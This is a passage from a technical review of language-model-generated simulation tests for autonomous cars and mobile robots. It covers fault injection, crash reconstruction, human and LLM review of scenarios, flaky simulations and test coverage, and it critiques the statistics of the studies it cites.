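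One request was to freeze the signal message, so that the car kept receiving the old colour after the light changed. The system produced a valid scenario, CARLA ran it with the fault active, and the car stopped at the red light. This looks like a successful test of the car's resistance to bad messages.

The timing in the trace reveals the mistake. The car's software has to decide whether to stop while it can still brake comfortably. With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 3.5 m/s², its stopping distance at speed v is

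v × 1 + v² / (2 × 3.5)

At 10 m/s, that is 24.3 metres. In this test, the freeze began after the car had decided to stop, so the wrong message could not affect the decision. GPT-4o received the evidence from the run and rewrote the request so that the freeze was in effect when the car decided whether to stop. The car then drove through the red light.

The exact start time of a freeze also matters because the fault preserves the colour the message shows at that moment. If the freeze begins just as the light turns red, it captures yellow and the car usually stops. For the car to receive a false green, the freeze has to begin before the light turns yellow.

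Wu and colleagues also check whether the message caused the violation. They simulate a copy of the car that receives correct information and can't affect the traffic. The test counts as a communication-induced failure only if the original car breaks the safety rule and the copy doesn't. In 60 of 112 CARLA scenes, the car made at least one decision while its information was wrong, but only one scene counted as a communication-induced failure.

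In a suite of 50 fault tests, 7 produced such a failure at first. The other 43 shouldn't all count as silent failures, because if a fault reaches the decision and the car copes, the test has worked and the car has passed. The team had deliberately included weak and badly timed faults, and in many cases the car's software detected or tolerated missing or old messages.

Searching for other parameter values and rewriting requests raised the number of failures from 7 to 32. The search ran on a simplified simulator, so its success rate in CARLA is uncertain. Rewriting a request can also replace the original test. For example, the frozen-signal case is labelled a "late freeze". The first run had already shown whether a late freeze is dangerous, and the revised scenario tests something different, so the system should keep both scenarios.

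Arithmetic can catch some ineffective faults before the simulation. The red-light software tolerates signal information up to 1 second old. The traffic light sends ten messages per second with a delay of 0.01 seconds, so losing k messages in a row makes the information at least 0.1k + 0.01 seconds old. Nine lost messages guarantee an age of only 0.91 seconds and ten guarantee 1.01 seconds, so a test meant to exceed the limit should drop at least ten in a row.

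### Separating the encounter from the response

Unlike AURORA, *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the scenario from the robot's performance. It addresses the same problem as repeated solving with Z3, in which the ego vehicle departs from the script and the planned encounter never happens. Rong, Wang and colleagues call this *closed-loop drift*.

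Each encounter is defined as three scenes that must occur in order. For a cut-in, another car first drives in the lane next to the ego vehicle. It then moves in front, passing within 1 metre of the ego vehicle and staying in view for at least half a second. Finally, it completes the merge 0.5 to 10 metres ahead. The same car has to perform the last two scenes, so the check fails if two different cars perform one each. A separate score records whether the ego vehicle collided, nearly collided, swerved, left the road or failed to resume normal driving.

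The team's method monitors the traffic and changes the other cars' speeds, routes or roles during the run. With two simple driving models that the team hadn't used for tuning, it completed all three scenes for each of the six kinds of encounter. Fixed scripts did so consistently only for overtaking. LASER, which uses a language model to direct the other cars during the run, did so only for hard braking. The results come from few runs, and the team designed both the method and the checks.

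The checks also don't fully separate whether the encounter happened from how the software responded to it. In the red-light test, the check requires the crossing car to come within 1 metre of the ego vehicle. Careful software could prevent this by stopping well short of the junction, and the check would then record that the encounter didn't happen. It would be fairer to check whether the two cars were on a collision course when the crossing car came into view.

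In the earlier study with the Z3 solver, Rong and colleagues wrote these checks by hand and reported success at two levels of tolerance for distance and timing. They describe generating such checks from natural language as an open research question. Hand-written checks take more work, but they aren't affected if the language model misreads the description.

### Crash reports as an outside reference

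Crash reconstructions are easier to check than most requests because the crash report already records what should happen. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) began with 100 US crash reports. Gemini 3 Flash estimated where the vehicles had started, and software sent them towards the reported crash location in CARLA. Of the 65 cases with usable maps, 13 (20%) produced no collision.

The software compared the simulated crash with the report for the remaining 52 scenarios, and all of them passed. The simulated crash had to be within 5 metres of the reported location, and each vehicle had to be going straight or turning as reported. The point of impact on each vehicle had to match to within two positions on a clock face, where 12 is the front.

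These checks don't depend on the language model's estimate, but they are quite loose. Allowing two clock positions either way covers five of the twelve, so a random point of impact would match 42% of the time. Both vehicles were also heading for the reported location, which makes the location check easy to pass. One use that Salsabil and Elbaum propose is for an engineer to give one of the vehicles new driving software. The crash may not recur then, which would be a good result only if the other vehicle still posed a threat.

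Other crash studies use related checks. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) counts a script as successful only if it runs and causes the requested type of collision. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) compares its scenarios with the original crash sketches. It judges the driving software separately, by California traffic rules, so the pass criteria don't depend on how the model interprets the crash report.

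### Checks on rendered video

A trace of positions and speeds may not show whether the fog looks thick enough or whether a van hides a pedestrian from the robot's camera. Models that interpret images can check some of this. *M4World* (2026) checks generated driving videos this way, using yes-or-no questions such as "Is this scene sunny?" Zhou and colleagues describe OmniTester, which uses GPT-4V to examine generated traffic scenarios and suggest corrections.

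*SimWorlds* (2026), which generates 3D scenes rather than robot tests, has a more detailed check. GPT-5.5 receives the request and five evenly spaced frames. It lists each object, spatial relation and movement in the request, then marks each one as present or missing. A reviewer can verify each of these answers more easily than a single overall score. A separate audit checks whether movements come from a real physical simulation, because vision models are unreliable at judging this.

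Five frames would be too few for the delivery robot's test. In a 20-second run, they would be 5 seconds apart, and the robot would travel up to 7.5 metres between them. For the test to be useful, the pedestrian should appear about 2.1 to 2.5 metres away, so the frames would probably miss the moment when this happens. The trace records that distance, so software could use it to find when the pedestrian enters the robot's path, then extract the camera frames just before and after to check whether the van had hidden the pedestrian until then.

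## Studies of review by people and by language models

A trace check can only test conditions that someone has written down, and people often notice what they left out only when they watch the run. A user who asks for a car that overtakes two others may not think about whether it should pass them one at a time until the simulator shows it passing both at once. Some systems therefore let the user correct the scenario in conversation. Others require an expert to approve it before it runs, or have a language model judge it.

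### Correcting a scenario in conversation

*Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (Miceli-Barone, Lascarides and Innes, 2023) describes an early dialogue system for driving tests, built with GPT-4. The researchers used 16 Scenic programs with English descriptions as examples and another 16 as tests. One of them played the user, who could watch the scenes, read the code and comment for up to five turns. GPT-4 got six scenarios right in the first turn, two more in the second and no more in later turns.

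In one failure, a car turning left was supposed to brake for a pedestrian, but the pedestrian walked parallel to the car on the wrong side of it, so the two could never meet. After a comment, GPT-4 moved the pedestrian to the other side, where the car usually hit them. After another comment, the car stopped and never started moving again.

One of the successes is also questionable as a test. The user saw near-crashes and asked for a higher safety distance, so GPT-4 made the ego vehicle brake earlier. If real driving software had been in control, the near-crash might have been what the engineer was looking for.

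Rubavicius, Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Code Generation*, tested the idea with 20 people who had driving licences. Each person described five of 25 road diagrams in their own words. The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama wrote a Scenic program for each description, and the person watched three runs in CARLA without seeing the code. They could then tick a box to say they were satisfied, which counted as success, or type a comment. The exchange could last up to four turns.

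Of the 100 conversations, 6% succeeded on the first turn and 28% by the fourth. The abstract describes this as a success rate 4.5 times higher than without extended conversation (28/6 is closer to 4.7). But both figures come from the same conversations, and a cumulative count can only go up. If every fresh attempt had a 6% chance of success with no feedback at all, four attempts would succeed

1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 22%

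of the time. The real figure for unaided attempts would probably be lower, because some diagrams are harder than others. Still, a control group that simply got four tries is needed to tell how much the conversation itself contributed.

The published example of a success raises the same doubt. The user wanted a car to wait while a pedestrian crossed before turning left at a three-way junction. The model merged each comment into the old description and wrote a new program from the result.

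| Turn | What the user added | What the new description kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the pedestrian crosses first, then the car moves | not the order |
| 3 | the pedestrian crosses the road the car is entering | not which road |
| 4 | the pedestrian is to the right of the car | crosses "to the right" |

The merging step lost two of the three corrections, but the user was satisfied in the end, perhaps partly because of a lucky sample. In one failed conversation, the user specified twice that the road had two lanes, and the description did not change at all. Errors of this kind affected 27.8% of the failed conversations. In 62.5% of them the code failed to run at least once, and in 82% it ran but produced the wrong scene. A newer model would presumably lose fewer comments.

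A second turn can settle anything the user can see, such as the order of events, which road, which side, or how many vehicles. It helps much less with the delivery robot's distances, because few people could tell from a video whether a pedestrian stepped out 2.0 or 2.6 metres ahead. Three runs are also a small sample for a probabilistic program. If the van fails to hide the pedestrian in one scene in ten, a user who watches three scenes will miss the fault 73% of the time.

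Chat2Scenic also takes corrections in a chat, but Gao and colleagues don't compare results with and without the conversation.

### Two-stage expert review

In *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues (2026) put an expert's review before the simulation. They tested packaged simulation models, which engineers can run without access to the equations inside. Their example was the oil cooling of a ship's engine, but a robotics team could divide the work in the same way.

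GPT-4.1 first writes goals without numbers, such as "if the engine load jumps, the oil temperature returns to its set value". The expert rejects goals that are unrealistic or contradict how the system behaves. The model then turns the remaining goals into plans with numbers. In one plan, the load rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after 150 seconds, and the oil must return to within one degree of its set value by 700 seconds. The expert checks the safety limits, the parameter ranges and whether the inputs could plausibly cause the outputs.

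The same plan shows why the second stage is needed. It requires the valve position to keep falling between 150 and 999 seconds, with only a tiny tolerance. A valve that overshot slightly and corrected itself would fail the test, even if the oil temperature was fine. AutoSimTest's approval step has no such check on the numbers, since the developer reads only prose.

Mughees and colleagues don't state how many goals or plans the expert rejected. The best substitute is six runs without an expert, in which 25 of 54 scenarios were valid. The share of valid scenarios in a single run ranged from 30% to 78%. With the expert, accuracy rose to "nearly 100%", but this result is almost guaranteed if the expert also decided which scenarios were valid.

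Reviewing the goals first probably saves time, since one bad goal can produce several bad plans. In one of the six runs, 7 goals led to 13 plans, and 8 of the resulting scenarios were invalid. Generating a batch took less than a minute, but the study doesn't report the expert's time.

### How reliable human reviewers are

Researchers often rely on people to inspect the driving scenarios they generate, according to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). In *Text2Scenario* (2025), fifteen students of automotive engineering and transportation watched videos of 23 generated scenarios and scored how well each matched its description. Their scores give some idea of how consistent such inspections are.

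Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 for the match and 0.76 for whether the traffic behaved plausibly. With 15 raters, such a figure can describe either a single rater or the average of all 15. If it describes the average, the reliability of one rater is only

0.92 / (15 − 14 × 0.92) ≈ 0.43

for the match, and about 0.17 for plausibility. An engineering team is more likely to have one reviewer than fifteen.

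The students may also have been too generous. They gave the match an average score of about 0.97, but GPT-4's actions for other road users had agreed with expert labels only 74% of the time for moving forward or braking, and 77% for moving sideways. The samples differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4 tended to misread "yield" as "decelerate", and the students may have missed this because on video a car that slows down looks much like one that yields.

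### Language models as judges

A language model can read a description of every run without tiring. In an early test of this kind of review, *Reality Bites* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and two small open models judge whether driving scenarios were realistic. The test used 64 realistic scenarios and 512 slightly altered versions, which the researchers also considered realistic. GPT-3.5 gave the most stable answers. But a model that called every scenario realistic would have had a perfect score, so the study doesn't show whether any of the models could spot an unrealistic one. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* (2025) turned the method into software that also measures how stable the answers are.

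Newer studies compare language-model judges with people, but the closest ones concern written reasoning about driving, not whole scenarios. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro voted on what a driving model wrote about a CARLA scene, for example whether it mentioned the pedestrian. On 200 samples, Cohen's kappa between the vote and human labels was above 0.94. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 for a Qwen judge that decided whether a predicted manoeuvre was correct.

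Both tasks were easier than judging a scenario against a requirement because the judge received the correct answer, which was the road user's type and position in the first study and the vehicle's true path in the second. A judge of scenarios could receive similar information if software extracted the positions and times from the trace.

A model that agrees closely with people on one task may not do so on another. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, GPT-5.4 also served as the judge. Its kappa with human raters was 0.40 for whether answers kept to the source text and only 0.14 for whether they were correct. It gave higher correctness scores than the human raters did, averaging 1.44 out of 2 compared with their 1.24.

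Pass criteria may be a particular weakness. In *D3-Gym* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one researcher scored 20 scripts that evaluate data analyses. Their scores matched for 90% of the scripts on the choice of measure, but for 80% on the threshold and tolerance. The difference is only two scripts, so this is weak evidence, but an oracle with the wrong threshold gives unreliable verdicts even if it measures the right quantity.

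### When the judge shares the mistake

Suppose the delivery robot approaches the parked van from the rear, and the generator interprets "behind a parked van" as next to the rear bumper. It will place the pedestrian in full view of the robot, and a judge that interprets the phrase the same way will approve the scenario.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scenarios, 200 are unfaithful, and the judge catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share with the generator. If it shares none, 40 unfaithful scenarios get through. If half of the 200 come from misreadings it shares, it misses all 100 of those and 20 of the others, so 120 get through. Testing the judge on errors that researchers planted by hand wouldn't reveal the problem, because those errors wouldn't include the generator's own misreadings.

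*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* uses GPT-4o mini to extract a crash scenario from a report and a police sketch, then to check its own draft against the same material. The results matched hand-written versions in 99% of the fields across 50 cases, but without a score from before the check, it's unclear how much the check contributed. Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous arrows in the sketches, which the model may well misread again when it checks its draft. Jelačić and colleagues warn that HASCO's judge may report a match when the simulation is flawed.

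Using models from different makers should help, but they can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Agreement between model judges is also a poor substitute for agreement with people. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) used three models to score edits of recorded driving scenes. All three ranked its new method first, but they disagreed on whether Cosmos or ChatSim was better at making scenes look as requested. GPT-4o and Gemini favored Cosmos, while Claude favored ChatSim.

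### Approving every scenario or auditing a sample

The best argument for human approval is that the engineer knows what the requirement was meant to say, while a language model judge is given only its text. Someone who understands the robot can also see when a test is too easy, which a literal reading of the requirement may not reveal. Mughees and colleagues recommend continuous supervision.

However, human review takes more time with every added scenario. Scenes in the 2023 dialogue study usually lasted 10 to 30 seconds, so watching three scenes for each of 1,000 scenarios would take 8 to 25 hours, not counting the time to read requirements and write comments. *Seeing Clearly, Forgetting Deeply* (2025) used GPT-4o to compare 1,000 samples of generated driving video because human rating is laborious and hard to reproduce, but it describes the model as a supplement to human raters and acknowledges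 that some bias is inevitable.

Review can also use up the time that generation saves. In *Text2Scenario*, experts needed more than 600 seconds on average to build a scenario by hand, compared with about 55 for GPT-4. If a reviewer spends t seconds on each draft and then has to rebuild a share r of them by hand, the pipeline saves human time only when

t + 600r < 600

The review has to take less than five minutes if half the drafts are rejected, which is roughly the rate in the unattended runs on the ship's engine, but it can take nine minutes if only 10% are rejected.

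A compromise is to have software and a model check everything and people audit a sample. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates scenarios for language-model agents instead of robots, had two people review 160 of its 960 scenarios. Of their separate judgements, 95.9% were passes, and the two reviewers agreed on 91.9% of the scenarios. An audit like this estimates the number of bad scenarios but doesn't remove the ones nobody reviewed. If the other 800 were similar, about 30 would fail. That failure rate might be acceptable in a large regression suite but not in the few tests that support a safety claim.

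The choice between full approval and automated review depends on error rates and reviewing time, and none of these studies measures both on the same scenarios. *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) offers a useful design from work on factory simulations. Two experts rated the same outputs without seeing each other's scores or the models' scores, and the agreement between the experts was used as the upper limit on what could be expected of a model judge.

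For robot tests, the experts would need the trace as well as the video, and would have to settle their disagreements to reach a reference verdict. The researchers could then count how many unfaithful scenarios a single human reviewer and a model judge each accepted, how many faithful ones each rejected, and how long the reviewer spent on each scenario. The set has to include enough unfaithful scenarios that the generator itself produced. A judge would have to catch 59 out of 59 unfaithful scenarios to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them. If 30% of drafts are unfaithful, that takes about 200 scenarios, which two experts could probably review in a few days.

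## Fault-finding experiments on robots and driving software

Engineers test robots largely to find faults, so several teams have evaluated their generated scenarios by running them against robot or driving software and counting the violations. But a violation does not always indicate a fault in the software, because the scenario may have made it unavoidable or the simulator may have caused it.

### People in a warehouse robot's way

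*Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes RVSG, developed with the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics. RVSG tests the navigation software of the company's TIAGo OMNI Base, a wheeled robot that moves goods. In the Gazebo simulator, the robot crosses a warehouse where two simulated people are working.

RVSG uses GPT-4.1 as a *vision-language model*, a language model that can also interpret images. Each scenario takes five steps:

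1. The model receives a labelled map, a grid of walkable points, the robot's route and a requirement.
2. It describes people at work, gives each person tasks, and turns the tasks into paths along the grid.
3. It checks the paths against the description and corrects them.
4. Separate software, HuNavSim, moves the people along their paths and makes them react to the robot.
5. The model receives the recorded positions and a violation score, then changes the paths to make the violation worse.

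RVSG revises the paths four times and keeps the best of the five versions. Its prompts also include earlier scenarios so that the model writes a different one.

PAL Robotics supplied three requirements: the robot must keep a safe distance, remain stable, and finish in a reasonable time. Wu and colleagues tested each requirement on five routes with ten scenarios per route, for 750 runs in total, including all the revisions. Their baseline was the same system without feedback or memory.

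| Requirement | Violation score | RVSG compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | average distance to the nearest object | smaller on all five routes, at best 0.39 m instead of 1.95 m |
| Stability | jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes | higher on four of five routes |
| Efficiency | time to reach the goal | 0.4 to 2.0 s longer on all five routes |

The study sets no pass mark for any of its scores, so it has no violation rate. The efficiency scenarios delayed the robot by only 2% to 7%, which most warehouse managers would probably still call reasonable. The published formula for jerk averages signed changes in acceleration, so all but the first and last acceleration values cancel out. The software presumably calculates jerk differently.

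Average distance is a poor measure of collision risk. A robot that stays 3 m away from everyone for most of its journey and then hits someone still has a high average. An average of 0.39 m suggests that someone was almost touching the robot for the whole route, which few warehouse workers would do.

Collision counts are more informative. Wu and colleagues used positions, directions and speeds to work out which collisions the robot caused, and counted those. On the route with the most obstacles, the average rose from 0.7 to 8.0. Eight separate accidents in a journey of about 20 seconds seem unlikely, so the software may have counted one long contact several times.

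Some of RVSG's advantage may come from keeping the best of five versions of each scenario. The baseline, which used no feedback, apparently had only one version of each. Giving the baseline five versions and keeping the best would show how much the feedback contributed.

The team then reran the best and worst scenarios 30 times each to measure how much the results varied. In the safe-distance tests, the standard deviation of robot-caused collisions was 5.6 for the best scenarios and 2.7 for the worst. Wu and colleagues interpret the larger spread as unstable robot behaviour. But larger counts usually vary more, and some of the variation may come from Gazebo or the simulated people.

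The reruns also show that a score from a single run is more reliable for safe distance than for efficiency. In the safe-distance tests, a run of the best scenario brought the robot closer to an object than a run of the worst about 76% of the time. In the efficiency tests, the best scenario caused a longer journey than the worst only about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Many of the scenarios that seemed best at delaying the robot probably got their scores by luck.

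### From crash reports to broken traffic rules

*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* evaluates each of the three stages of its crash-report system separately.

First, GPT-4o mini writes the intermediate descriptions. They match the 50 hand-written references 99% overall, with 100% for the environment and road, 98% for the pass criteria and 97% for the actors. The abstract swaps the last two figures. The team argues that such references need a measure of agreement between annotators, but reports none for its own.

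Second, templates turn the description into a Scenic program, and two people compare the resulting scenes with the original sketches. For the two types of road layout with the best results, more than 80% of their ratings were a full match. For T-junctions, nearly 90% were at least a close match.

Third, the open-source driving system Autoware drives the ego vehicle in CARLA while a monitor checks 11 California traffic rules. Tests of six scenarios found 13 violations.

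Even small errors add up across these stages. Suppose that each actor field is correct 97% of the time and that a two-car crash has six of them: a type, a behaviour and a position for each car. If errors are independent, all six are correct in

0.97⁶ ≈ 83%

of cases. Requiring correct pass criteria as well lowers this to 82%. If the templates then turn nine out of ten correct descriptions into faithful scenes, only 73% of the reports end up as the right test. In practice, a confusing report probably causes several errors at once, which would leave more of the other reports fully correct.

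Missing information is another source of error. If a report doesn't give a car's speed, the software uses 10 m/s. If it doesn't give the other car's direction, the software makes that car approach from the opposite direction, which the team calls the "highest risk configuration", so the simulation can include a head-on encounter that never happened.

The violations are weak evidence of faults in Autoware. One assessor counted 13 violations and the other 11, close to the expected 13, and the team takes this as evidence that the tests are useful. But the expected violations come from crashes that people caused. In one report, a driver fell asleep and drifted across the centre line. Competent driving software shouldn't repeat such mistakes, so if the violations recur reliably, the scenario is probably forcing them.

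In the T-junction scenario, the violation was clearly not Autoware's fault. The scenario reproduced a brake failure from the report, which forced a vehicle into the junction. If that was the ego vehicle, Autoware had no way to stop. If it was the other car, Autoware didn't commit the violation. The curve scenario includes a red-light violation, although the template places curves in a rural setting.

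The team also reports that 2,000 random variations of each scenario "consistently" triggered the intended violations, but gives no rate. Running the same variations with a very cautious reference driver would help identify the cause of the violations. If that driver broke the same rules just as often, the scenario would be the likely cause.

### Twenty tests from 2,295 crash records

In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) limited themselves to 20 scenarios. They started with 2,295 US records of crashes involving automated vehicles and removed those with redacted descriptions or movements that were hard to simulate, which left 235. Software sorted these into 20 groups by road type, the two vehicles' movements, the presence of a work zone, and the wording of the description.

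GPT-5.2 wrote one scenario per group. It first rewrote the crash as a story that the MetaDrive simulator could reproduce, then chose positions, speeds and behaviours. If the cars stayed too far apart in the first run, it adjusted the numbers to bring them closer.

The ego vehicle followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for choosing a car's speed from the traffic ahead. Because the model stands in for real driving software, its failures are evidence about the test generator but not about any particular car.

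Parashar and Fan count a gap of less than 2 metres as a collision. Five of the 20 scenarios met this definition, four of them before any adjustment. Two of the five gaps were 1.30 and 1.37 metres, so whether the cars touched depends on where the software measured from. The paper also describes a side collision at a roundabout, but the smallest gap it lists for that scenario is 3.61 metres.

Four of the five collisions were in scenarios with traffic cones, which the driving rule handled badly. One of these scenarios shouldn't have had cones, because it belonged to a group for motorway crashes without a work zone, but GPT-5.2 added "a short line of traffic cones" to the story. A count of collisions would include this one as a failure, even though the scenario tested the wrong situation.

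Parashar and Fan report that 17 of the 20 scenarios completely matched the group they belong to. But five of the rewritten stories contradict their group, for example by having the ego vehicle drive straight when it should turn left. Only one of those five is among the three reported mismatches, so either the next step corrected the other four or the count of 17 is too high.

### When a violation is a fault

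For the delivery robot and the parked van, an engineer would have to rule out several other explanations before reporting a fault:

- The collision was unavoidable, as with the pedestrian who steps out 1.0 m ahead.
- The situation was unrealistic, because the pedestrian walked through the van.
- The test was outside the intended conditions of use, for example on ice when the robot is designed for dry pavements.
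- The simulator caused the failure, perhaps because the van's invisible collision shape stuck out further than its picture.
- The failure happened once and never again.

An earlier system, *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), had to deal with the same problems. It used GPT-4 to turn accident reports into tests for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The table compares its precautions with those of the other three studies.

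| Concern | Wu and colleagues | Extended Scenic pipeline | Parashar and Fan | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | count collisions the robot causes | none reported | exclude head-on crashes and hits from behind | none reported |
| Unrealistic | people react to the robot; manual review | real crashes; comparison with sketches | real crashes, rewritten | real crashes |
| Outside intended use | routes and requirements chosen with the manufacturer | none reported | none reported | none reported |
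| Simulator artefact | none reported | none reported | exclude crashes at the start or end of a run | bypass simulated perception, which is delayed |
| Not repeatable | 30 reruns of best and worst scenarios | random variations, but no identical reruns | none reported | five repeats of the whole experiment |

Some of these precautions can hide real faults. Bypassing perception prevents a slow simulator from causing false failures, but it also prevents tests from revealing that Apollo overlooked a car. Excluding hits from behind avoids blaming the ego vehicle for someone else's mistake, but it could also hide a fault such as braking hard for no reason.

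Whether a collision was avoidable needs more attention, because a robot can cause one by driving into someone even when it had no time to stop. The solver by Zeng and colleagues searches for a safe response before it accepts an attack, but a crash then shows only that the planner missed a response that was safe under the solver's assumptions. The other studies could add a similar check.

An engineer also needs to know whether two violations have the same cause. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied this with Autoware in CARLA. They started from failures found by DriveFuzz, a program that repeatedly changes scenarios to provoke violations. Of its 1,000 runs, 169 triggered at least one automatic check for collisions, red-light violations, lane departures or getting stuck. Human reviewers found different violations from the recorded ones in 13 of these 169 runs and marked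 19 as uncertain.

Cao and colleagues then had six language models write variations on 30 of these failures, so engineers could check whether a software update had fixed the problem. Of 180 variations, 94 triggered a violation, but reviewers could confirm the original cause in only 65. At least 29 of the 94 violations, nearly a third, therefore had a different or unclear cause.

In one case, the car originally collided with a road user who was blocking its route. When the model received only the scenario and the label "collision", its variation made the car run a red light instead. An engineer who counted that as the same failure might wrongly conclude that an update hadn't fixed the original problem. Giving the model a description of the cause increased the number of confirmed matches from 53 to 65, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

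The full set of 360 variations also included 10 runs in which a road user failed to appear and 10 that froze. Neither problem is evidence of a driving fault, so a test program should report such runs separately.

### Runs that don't repeat

Running the same test twice can give different results. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists several causes in tests of a small mobile robot in Gazebo, including physics calculations, rounding, the order in which processes run, and message delays between software components. Their effects can add up until the robot takes a different path and the verdict changes. RVSG also runs its robot in Gazebo, so its variability scores probably include some of this noise.

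Driving simulators have the same problem. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios in CARLA and MetaDrive were *flaky*, meaning their results varied because the runs weren't deterministic. The rate depends heavily on the setup. According to Valle and colleagues, *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that up to 74% of tests were flaky in some combinations of simulator and driving software.

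The driving software can also make test results vary. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports that many failures of Apollo in the SVL simulator were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo wasn't deterministic. The simulator also became slower and less responsive after many tests, so a scenario's result might depend on how many tests had run before it.

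Flakiness matters most after a repair. Suppose a fault makes the delivery robot hit the pedestrian in 30% of runs. If an engineer changes the software and runs the test once, the robot has a 70% chance of passing even if the change did nothing. The chance of missing the fault in n runs is 0.7ⁿ, so it takes nine runs to bring that chance below 5%. For a fault that appears in only 5% of runs, it would take 59 runs.

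Searching makes this worse because it selects unusual results. If 1,000 harmless scenarios each have a 1% chance of a random failure, a search will find about ten failures, and most will disappear when rerun. Rerunning only the failures takes much less computing time than rerunning everything, so there is little reason to skip it. However, it won't reveal faults that didn't appear the first time.

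Valle and colleagues shortened failing tests with *delta debugging*, which removes parts of a test and keeps each removal if the failure still occurs. They adapted it to flaky systems by repeating runs and comparing the results statistically. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they contained fewer events that could alter the run.

A failure that repeats every time can still be a simulator artefact. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes earlier studies in which failures from one driving simulator did not occur in another, and shows that the same lane-keeping system drives quite differently across simulators. A failure that occurs in two independent simulators is less likely to be an artefact. If only one simulator produces the failure, the engineer still doesn't know which simulator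 is right and may have to reproduce the situation on a test track.

### Searching for failures and covering a requirement

A search for failures succeeds when it makes the software fail, whereas covering a requirement means testing the range of situations it applies to, including those where the software passes. These goals often conflict, because a search that has found one weakness can produce many more failures by slightly changing the same scenario.

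Tang and colleagues' experiment with Apollo shows how large the difference can be. They gave each method 1,400 simulations and sorted the resulting collisions by what the vehicles had done beforehand:

| Method | Collisions | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 64 | 2 |
| AV-Fuzzer, an older search method | 297 | 4 |
| LeGEND without its intermediate description | 28 | 2 |
| LeGEND | 96 | 11 |

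AV-Fuzzer found three times as many collisions as LeGEND but far fewer types, so the number of collisions alone is a misleading way to compare them. The experiment wasn't entirely fair to AV-Fuzzer, since the team limited it to one type of road and a fixed number of vehicles.

LeGEND's 11 types aren't full coverage either. It found the last of them after about 1,354 simulations on average, almost at the end of the budget, so a longer search would probably have found more. The types also depend on the 20 accident reports the team selected. If none of the reports involved a pedestrian behind a parked van, the search would have had little chance of testing that situation.

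RVSG's more severe violations also came with some loss of variety. In its safe-distance tests, the recorded movements were less varied than the baseline's on all five routes, even though the written descriptions were more varied. Different descriptions of warehouse work apparently led to similar encounters with the robot. Wu and colleagues suggest combining guided and unguided generation, because unguided generation sometimes found rare cases that guided generation missed.

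Scenarios aimed at one requirement can also make the robot violate another. On RVSG's straight route, the efficiency scenarios led to an average of 5.8 robot-caused collisions, compared with 5.3 for the scenarios designed to bring the robot too close to something. Those collisions may be worth investigating, but they aren't evidence that the robot is too slow.

Parashar and Fan come closest to measuring coverage. They count 25 possible combinations of road type, movements and work zone, of which 14 occur in the crash records. Their 20 tests cover 11 combinations, or 79% of those in the records but only 44% of those possible. They note that the field has no agreed definition of coverage. One scenario per combination is also weak evidence, since a car that passes at one speed may fail at another.

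For the delivery robot, an engineer could list the conditions that matter before generating any tests. Two sides of the van, two pedestrian heights, two light levels and three robot speeds make 24 combinations. A search might find 300 collisions but leave 23 of these combinations untested, because every collision involves a child stepping out from the left at dusk while the robot is at full speed.

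Only runs of faithful scenarios should count towards coverage. Silent failures then add nothing to the total, and a run of a faithful scenario counts the same whether or not the robot stops safely.
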